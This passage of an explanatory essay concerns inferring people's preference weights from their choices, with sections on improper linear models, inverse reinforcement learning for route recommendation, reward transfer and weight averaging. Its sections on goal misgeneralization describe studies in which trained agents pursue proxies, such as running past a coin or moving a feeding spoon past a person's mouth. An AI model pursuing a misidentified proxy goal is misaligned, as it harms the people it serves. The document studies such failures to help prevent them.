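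If the two weightings give normally distributed scores with correlation *r*, they rank a share 1 − arccos(*r*)/π of random pairs in the same order. Someone who picks between two random routes using the wrong weights then improves on a coin toss, on average, by *r* times as much as someone who uses the right weights.

| Correlation between the values | Correlation between the totals | Pairs ranked alike |
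|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.32 | 40% |
| 0 | 0.22 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 72% |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 96% |

An observer who gets the driver's priorities almost exactly backwards still secures 93% of the possible gain for her when ρ = 0.9, but when the values conflict, as in the top row, she would be better off if he chose at random.

A mistake in the weights does little harm for the same reason that the weights are hard to find. If the weights in each weighting sum to 1, the two totals for a route differ by (*w*₁ − *v*₁)(*x*₁ − *x*₂), where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the route's scores. The mistake therefore matters only as far as the two scores differ, and they differ little when the values are highly correlated. Those differences are also the observer's only evidence about how she divides her concern between time and fuel.

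For a noisy driver with weak preferences, the variance of the estimated difference between her coefficients grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ) as the correlation ρ rises. The variance of the quantity this difference multiplies in the log-odds shrinks in proportion to 1 − ρ, so the two effects cancel exactly. With 400 choices, the typical resulting error in the log-odds of an ordinary choice is 0.1, whatever the correlation.

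This works because when the weight on one value is too high, the weight on the other is too low. If both coefficients are too high, correlation makes the error in the log-odds larger. But if they are equally inflated, the observer would mostly overestimate her sharpness and still rank most routes correctly.

### Random weights and equal weights

Psychologists worked out much of this while trying to predict outcomes such as students' grades. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces the idea to a 1938 paper by Samuel Wilks on weighted sums of positively correlated variables. Sums with different weights can be strongly correlated even when the variables themselves are uncorrelated. For example, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80.

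Researchers had found that a weighted sum fitted to an expert's judgments often predicts the outcome better than the expert does. A common explanation was that the fitted weights capture the expert's policy and leave out her inconsistency. In 1974, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this by replacing the fitted weights with random ones. They put the variables on a common scale, decided in advance which direction each should count in, and drew 10,000 sets of weights for each dataset. Dawes reports these correlations with the true outcome:

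| Outcome | Judges | Weights fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
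| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

On average, random weights did about as well as the weights fitted to the judges, so the success of the fitted weights was poor evidence that they had captured any judge's policy. An observer can run the same comparison on a driver by predicting her new trips with random non-negative weights. If the random weights do nearly as well as the learned ones, the accuracy of the learned weights is no reason to believe that they are hers.

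Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, set out to prove that using equal weights reduces explained variance only slightly. In a simple example, the best coefficient for a single predictor is 0.9, and using anything from 0.8 to 1.0 lowers explained variance by at most one percentage point. His main theorem concerns *k* uncorrelated predictors whose true coefficients are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75. He calculates the expected loss from using 0.5 for all of them as *k*/96, but his integral omits the density of the uniform distribution, and the correct figure is *k*/48. For three predictors, the expected loss is therefore about 6 percentage points instead of 3.

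Wainer adds that the loss is smaller when the predictors are correlated. That is true if the coefficient errors offset each other, as they do when the weights sum to 1. If the errors are independent, as in his theorem, correlation does not change the expected loss.

Equal weights can also predict worse than regression when the sample is large. With 861 patients and 11 test scores, regression predicted new cases much better, at 0.46 against 0.34. Dawes himself says that regression needs about 15 or 20 observations per predictor to do better than equal weights, and this study had 78. Wainer acknowledges that Einhorn and Hogarth, who studied the same question a year earlier, did not support equal weights when a large sample gives clear evidence against them.

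The blog post *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression"* (2018) makes a similar criticism of a later paper that argues for simple weights. Fixing the weights in advance is an extreme form of regularisation. It introduces bias but removes all the variance from estimating the weights, so it should outperform regression when data are scarce and noisy. According to the post, the paper criticises regression without explaining this.

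The success of equal weights is also not evidence that anyone cares equally about everything. If time and fuel have a correlation of 0.9, the totals under equal weights have a correlation of 0.98 with the totals of a driver who weights time at 0.9 and fuel at 0.1.

### Disagreement about the best options

Remus and Jenicke (1978) argued that correlation is the wrong measure because it doesn't account for how serious each kind of mistake is. Dawes replied that most social decisions involve picking the best of several options, and that a correlation reflects rankings well. But a high correlation over all the options can hide disagreement about the few that have a chance of being picked.

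Take routes A, B and C from earlier and add two poor ones:

| Route | Time | Fuel | Cost with weights (0.9, 0.1) | Cost with weights (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| B | 12 | 9 | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| C | 9 | 13 | 9.4 | 12.6 |
| D | 16 | 17 | 16.1 | 16.9 |
| E | 18 | 19 | 18.1 | 18.9 |

Across the five routes, time and fuel have a correlation of 0.82, and the two weightings rank 7 of the 10 pairs in the same order. They rank all three pairs among A, B and C in opposite orders, and among those routes the correlation is −0.89. C ranks first under the weighting that favours time, but it would give a driver with weights of (0.1, 0.9) a weighted total of 12.6 instead of 9.3. We should expect such conflicts among good routes, because any route worse than another on both values has already been eliminated.

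Dawes describes a decision by the Denver police that shows what a weighting guarantees here and what it leaves open. In the 1970s, the city was arguing about which bullet its officers should use. Hammond and Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate bullets on how well they stop an attacker and how likely they are to cause serious injury or harm bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights for these three ratings, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones, and the city adopted a bullet that scored better than the old one on all three. The two kinds of harm were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights in effect counted harm about twice as heavily as stopping power.

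Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet, and that any weighting would have picked one of those eight. This is guaranteed without any data, as long as every weight is positive. But which of the eight is best depends on the weights.

An observer who wants to rely on a learned ranking should therefore test it on options the agent might seriously consider. He can collect new sets of options of the usual kind, remove any option that is worse than another on every value, and find the best remaining option under several weightings that fit the data. If the best option is usually the same, or the best options differ little in value under each weighting, he can use any of the weightings. Reproducing the observed routes is not enough, since in Roadworld weights that did so still ranked up to 5% of random pairs differently.

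### Route recommendations in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, learned a reward from drivers' trips to recommend routes. They divided a network of about 200 million road segments into regions and trained a separate model for each. Their algorithm assumes that a driver chooses noisily over the next few segments and then takes the best route to the destination. In their test areas, the algorithm gave the most accurate routes when the noisy choices covered ten segments, and with that setting it trained 70% faster than a standard maximum-entropy method.

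A recommendation counted as correct only if it matched every segment of the driver's actual route. The baseline was the fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, an improvement of about 16%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the improvement was about 24%, measured in nine test areas because worldwide data were not available. The average overlap between recommended and actual driving routes rose less, from 69% to 72%.

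Much of this improvement came from parameters that nobody could sensibly read as values:

| Reward model, driving in the nine test areas | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Learned weighted sum of road features | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 46.3% |
| Neural network plus a separate parameter for each segment | 50.3% |

Some of the separate parameters correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment. Interpreting that reward as a value would imply that drivers enjoy passing the gate. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the learned rewards will not reflect users' preferences. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation. Many of them presumably followed its suggestions, so the model may have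 partly learned what the app already recommended.

The result is still evidence of better prediction, because the test routes were not used in training. But they came from the same two-week period and regions as the training routes. When Barnes and colleagues applied a model outside the region it was trained on, it was less accurate.

A learned weighting is guaranteed to avoid options that are worse on every value. Its other guarantees for new choices depend on those choices resembling the old ones, and above all on the values remaining correlated as before. If an observer attributes weights of (0.9, 0.1) to a driver whose weights are (0.1, 0.9), he ranks 88% of pairs as she would when the correlation is 0.9, but only 57% when it is zero, while guessing would get 50%.

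## Using the weights for anything beyond predicting the same choices

Weightings that predict the same trips can recommend different routes once the available routes change. A traveller who took route A over B and C has a time weight *w* between 1/3 and 3/4, and every weight in that range predicts that she will take A again. Suppose that on a trip to a new destination, route D costs 10 units of time and 14 of fuel, and route E costs 14 of time and 10 of fuel. Her total cost is 14 − 4*w* for D and 10 + 4*w* for E, so D is better for her if *w* is above 0.5 and E if it is below.

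If the observer's algorithm returned a weight of 0.7, he will recommend D. If her true weight is 0.4, D costs her 12.4 and E costs her 11.6, so following his advice leaves her 0.8 worse off.

Pairs like D and E are rare on roads where time and fuel rise and fall together, but they could become common if a fast motorway opened where cars burn a lot of fuel.

### Choosing a route without knowing the weight

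Instead of picking one weight, the observer can work out how badly each route could turn out over the whole interval. Suppose there may also be a compromise route F, which costs 11.5 on both time and fuel:

| Route | Regret if *w* = 1/3 | Regret if *w* = 3/4 | Worst-case regret | Average cost if all weights from 1/3 to 3/4 are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 | 11.83 |
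| E | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 12.17 |
| F | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 11.50 |

He only needs to check the two ends of the interval, because a route's regret is largest at one of them. With three or more values, he would check the corners of the feasible set. To minimize his worst-case regret, he should pick F if it exists and D otherwise.

He could instead minimise the average cost under a prior. Since the costs are linear in *w*, only the mean of the prior matters. If all weights in the interval are equally likely, the mean is 0.54, and he again picks F if it exists and D otherwise. When there are only two routes, using this prior always leads to the same choice as minimising worst-case regret, because both methods pick the route with the lower cost at the midpoint of the interval. A prior with a mean of 0.45 would lead him to pick E instead of D.

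The two rules can conflict when there are three routes. If F is replaced with a slightly worse compromise that costs 12.1 on both time and fuel, the new route isn't the best at any weight, because at every weight D or E costs 12 or less. But its worst-case regret is 1.10, which is lower than D's 1.33, so the worst-case rule picks it. The rule is arguably too cautious here, since the new route costs 0.27 more than D on average and reduces the worst-case regret by only 0.23. The worst case also occurs at an end of the interval, where her weight may be very unlikely to lie.

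A defender of the rule can reply that the average is only as reliable as the prior, which her past choices can't correct within the interval. The errors also don't cancel over repeated trips, because if her weight is 0.35, D is the wrong route every time. An average makes more sense for an app with many users whose weights are spread roughly as the prior assumes. For a single traveller, worst-case regret is easier to defend, especially if a mistake would be hard to undo, but in the example with the 12.1 route it gives too little protection to justify what she gives up.

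Often the observer can just ask her whether she prefers D or E. If she answers correctly, she avoids an average regret of 0.27 and a possible regret of 1.33, compared with being sent on D. So under the equal prior, asking is worthwhile if it bothers her less than a regret of 0.27 would. If F is available, asking her to pick among all three routes reduces her regret by only 0.08 on average and 0.50 at most, compared with taking F. Her answer about D and E would also help on later trips, because it would show whether her weight is above or below 0.5.

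### How far a learned reward transfers

The new choice may come from an environment in which the same actions have different outcomes. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) study when a learned reward still works in such an environment. They call a reward transferable if an agent that follows it there loses at most a small amount of the demonstrator's true reward.

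Watching the demonstrator in two environments that pass the rank test is not enough to learn her preferences when the data are limited. In one counterexample, there are two states, and she prefers one of them. In the first environment, her actions don't affect where she goes. In the second, one action makes her slightly more likely to stay in the state she doesn't like. If this effect is tiny, her behaviour barely depends on her preferences, and a learned reward with the opposite sign fits her behaviour in both environments almost perfectly.

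The mistake becomes serious in a third environment, where she can choose whether to stay in the good state. Under the paper's choice rule, she would leave it about 34% of the time because she chooses noisily. An agent with the learned reward would leave it about 64% of the time.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank test with *principal angles*. In each environment, the potential-shaping changes to the reward, which don't affect behaviour, form a flat space, like a plane through the origin. Principal angles measure how two environments' spaces are tilted relative to each other. The first angle is always zero, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect behaviour in either environment. The second measures how close the environments come to sharing another change that doesn't affect behaviour.

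If θ is this second angle, the loss in any new environment is at most

(misfit in the two observed environments) / (constant × sin²(θ/2)).

The misfit is how far the demonstrator's behaviour falls short of optimal under the learned reward. With the same misfit and constant, the bound is about 66 times larger at 10° than at 90°, and about 6,600 times larger at 1°. Two environments can therefore differ enough to identify the reward in theory but too little to be useful.

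When only one environment has been observed, the guarantee covers new environments that are similar to it, as measured by the largest principal angle. The bound includes a term that grows with this angle and does not shrink with more demonstrations.

These results assume that the demonstrator has the same reward everywhere, follows a known noise rule and sometimes visits every state. They do not cover deterministic choosers. The constants in the bound can be very large. For the usual entropy-based noise, one factor is about 485 million when the discount factor is 0.9 and the largest reward equals the noise level, so the bound is more useful for comparing environments than for calculating a safety margin. In simulated grids with wind from different directions, stronger wind increased the second angle, and the learned rewards transferred better.

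Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens after someone has chosen one of the rewards that fit. The usual procedure estimates the reward from the demonstrations and then computes the best behaviour in the new environment, so any fitting error in the first step carries into the second. They solve both steps together, which largely cancels this error. They call the method "minimax" because one part of the algorithm searches for solutions to the equations while another searches for places where they fail. Despite the name, the method does not protect against the worst weighting in a feasible set.

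A test of the method in a simulator of sepsis treatment used 2,500 demonstrated episodes from the original environment and 25,000 episodes of unrestricted behaviour from the new one. At the lowest noise level tested, solving the steps together reduced the squared error in the estimated value of each state from 83.4 to 6.7. But regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, so treatment improved only slightly despite the much better value estimates.

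The method assumes that the demonstrator follows the logit rule and that the reward is the same in both environments. It also needs a convention to pick one reward, such as fixing the reward for giving no treatment. This convention doesn't affect the predicted behaviour in the original environment, but it can change which treatment looks best in the new one. No number of demonstrations from the original environment would reveal the mistake.

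A learned reward may not even transfer better than a plain copy of the behaviour. In the random environments that Villin and colleagues generated, they compared rewards with copied behaviour, each learned from a single environment. These are the largest losses in 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100:

| Learned from one environment | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
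| A reward | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| A copy of the behaviour | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Ng and Russell's argument that a reward is the more transferable description of a task therefore depends on learning enough of the reward. Rewards learned from several environments did much better than the copy in the evenly varied set. In the unevenly varied set, they clearly outperformed the copy only when the algorithm chose which environments to watch instead of going through them in turn.

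### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

Even someone who knew exactly what an agent wants could not always predict what it will do in a new situation, because its choice also depends on its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on what an observer can predict. They assume the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original environment. The observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility.

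In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. A hospital wants to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Records of patients who naturally had that blood pressure aren't enough to determine how well each treatment would work, because those patients may differ from the others in ways nobody recorded. On a scale from −1 to 1, the AI's estimate of the second treatment's advantage could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

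These bounds are tighter if the observer has seen the agent in several environments. The new condition tends to be easier to predict if it was already common in the original data. But if the observer knows only that something will change and not how, he can't rule out any decision.

Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that pursues a proxy correlated with the goal the observer measures. If at least 90% of the outcomes that are good by the observer's measure are also good by the agent's proxy, the bounds in the example widen to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy and the goal are related, the bounds cover the whole scale, from −1 to 1. A strong correlation in the original environment can therefore leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

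An observer who knew the traveller's weight on time, but not how long she expected a new road to take, would face the same difficulty.

### Agents that followed the wrong feature

Researchers have broken correlations in simulations to find out which feature an agent had learned to follow. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game where the only reward came from collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

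In another test, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then put it in a maze with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. A preference for yellow things and a preference for lines both fitted the training rewards, so something else about the agent or its training must have favoured colour.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level also learned to collect it elsewhere.

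Success rates can hide the problem. An agent in *CoinRun* (2023) collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline that moved or jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50%. The difference could easily come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava, so its success rate is weak evidence that it was even partly trying to collect the coin.

The failures in Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, are closer to the problem of estimating weights, because the reward itself was learned. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between the movements of simulated robots, then trained robots to maximise either the learned or the true reward:

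| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the person's mouth from the front, so the spoon got closer to the mouth as it moved forward. The model learned to reward forward movement instead of closeness, and the robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and towards the back of the person's head.

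The robots in these tests broke the correlation without any change to the environment. They searched for movements with a high learned reward, which took them into situations that were missing from the comparisons. A route planner can do the same on an unchanged road network. If it searches thousands of routes for the one that scores best at a time weight of 0.7, it will tend to find fast routes that use a lot of fuel, such as D, even if drivers seldom take them. An observer who plans to use his estimated weights to optimise routes therefore needs to test them on the routes the planner finds as well as on the routes people already take.

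Recent work has tried to prevent such failures by changing what training optimises. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that training is never perfect. Suppose a simulated mouse scores at most 1 for reaching cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner has an average score within 0.01 of the best possible, so training that is accurate only to within 0.01 may produce such a mouse. It will usually fail if most mazes after training have the cheese elsewhere.

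One proposal is to train the mouse to minimise its largest expected regret over all available mazes. During training, an adversary keeps picking mazes in which the mouse does much worse than it could. For this mouse, those are mazes with the cheese away from the corner. If training gets within 0.01 of the best possible result by this standard, the mouse provably also scores within 0.01 of the best for any mix of these mazes.

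In their experiments, ordinary training needed the cheese to be away from the corner in about 10% of mazes, whereas all the regret-based methods worked with 1%. The methods were less reliable on a harder task involving keys and chests. One of them did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score from the best score so far, which was too low in levels where the agent had never done well.

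Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the same criterion that picked route F, but they know the goal and consider the worst maze. The traveller's observer knows the routes, so he considers the worst weight instead. He can't use their method directly, because he would need the weight he is trying to find to calculate her regret on a new route.

### Inferring an agent's goal and training one

An observer who infers a driver's weights is estimating something she already has, and his estimate may be wrong. A developer who trains an agent chooses the reward, but the agent may learn to pursue something else. Langosco and colleagues point out that several goals fit the same data in both cases. Only the developer, however, can move the coin and reward the agent for finding it. The observer can offer the driver a new choice, but he learns the right answer only when she chooses.

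The developer's advantage depends on the reward being right in unusual situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it is, but acknowledge that in practice a reward may be badly specified in these cases.

Developers who train an agent on people's preferences face both problems. Tien and colleagues explain that the learned reward may depend on the wrong feature, and that an agent trained on a perfect reward may still follow a proxy. If the agent behaves badly in a new situation, the developer can compare the learned reward's scores for the bad behaviour and for a good alternative. In the feeding task, the robot's actual behaviour scored 277 under the learned reward and the behaviour of a robot trained on the true reward scored 124, so the learned reward was at fault. If the good behaviour had scored higher, the developer should have looked for the fault in the robot's training.

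### Telling a person what she values

Some uses of the weights can go wrong even when the choices and environment stay the same. Skalse and Abate distinguish between using inferred preferences to imitate someone and using them to understand her, and it matters only for understanding her whether the preferences are actually hers.

Suppose an app tells the traveller who took A that she "puts time first". The statement is true if her weight on time is 0.7 and false if it is 0.4. If all weights between 1/3 and 3/4 are equally likely, the statement is wrong 40% of the time, even though the app predicts her choice among A, B and C perfectly. If she believes it and sets her preferences to favour time, the app may later send her on D when E would suit her better.

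The app can still tell her anything that holds for the whole interval, though such statements are less striking than "you put time first". If she always picks the route with the lowest weighted cost, it can say that she cares about both time and fuel, because her weight on time is at least 1/3 and her weight on fuel is at least 1/4. It can also say that she would accept one more unit of time to save more than three units of fuel, and that she would have taken B if she had cared only about fuel.

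Explanations that involve an agent's beliefs can be even harder to support. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI system intends to be fair, meaning that it expects its decision to be equally good for someone if they had belonged to a different group. If the average outcome for the person's actual group is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the system could expect a different group to change the outcome by anything from −0.6 to 0.4. Such a range always includes zero, which is perfect fairness, and is always 1 wide, so the system's behaviour can never prove that it intends to be unfair or show that it is close to fair. This holds even if the observer can predict every decision the system makes in its usual environment.

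### Averaging weights across people

A town deciding whether to build road D or road E might average its residents' weights on time and build D if the average is above 0.5. Suppose all the residents currently take A. The search described in the Roadworld section returns a weight of 0.36 for every resident if it starts at 0.2, and 0.67 if it starts at 0.9. The town would build E in the first case and D in the second, although both sets of weights predict every trip correctly.

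Surveying more residents doesn't help if they all face the same three routes. Averaging reduces random errors, but here every estimate can be wrong in the same direction. The true average could be anywhere from 1/3 to 3/4, however many residents are surveyed.

Averaging weights can mislead the town even when it knows everyone's weights exactly. Suppose two residents have time weights of 0.7 and 1/3. Their average is 0.52, which makes D the better choice. If fuel is measured in a unit half as large, D uses 28 units and E uses 20. The residents' choices stay the same, but the time weights that describe them become 0.82 and 0.50. At the new average of 0.66, D scores 16.09 and E scores 16.03, where lower is better, so the town should build E.

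This happens because rescaling each person's weights to sum to 1 changes how much that person's preferences count, by an amount that depends on the units. In the original units, D saves the first resident 1.6 and E saves the second resident 1.33. If a unit of cost matters more than 1.2 times as much to the second resident as to the first, E is better for the pair. The town can't learn this ratio from their separate route choices, because multiplying all of one person's costs by ten doesn't change which route she prefers. The town has to decide how to compare the residents' costs before averaging them, for example by counting an hour of anyone's time equally, and it should state that decision alongside the result.
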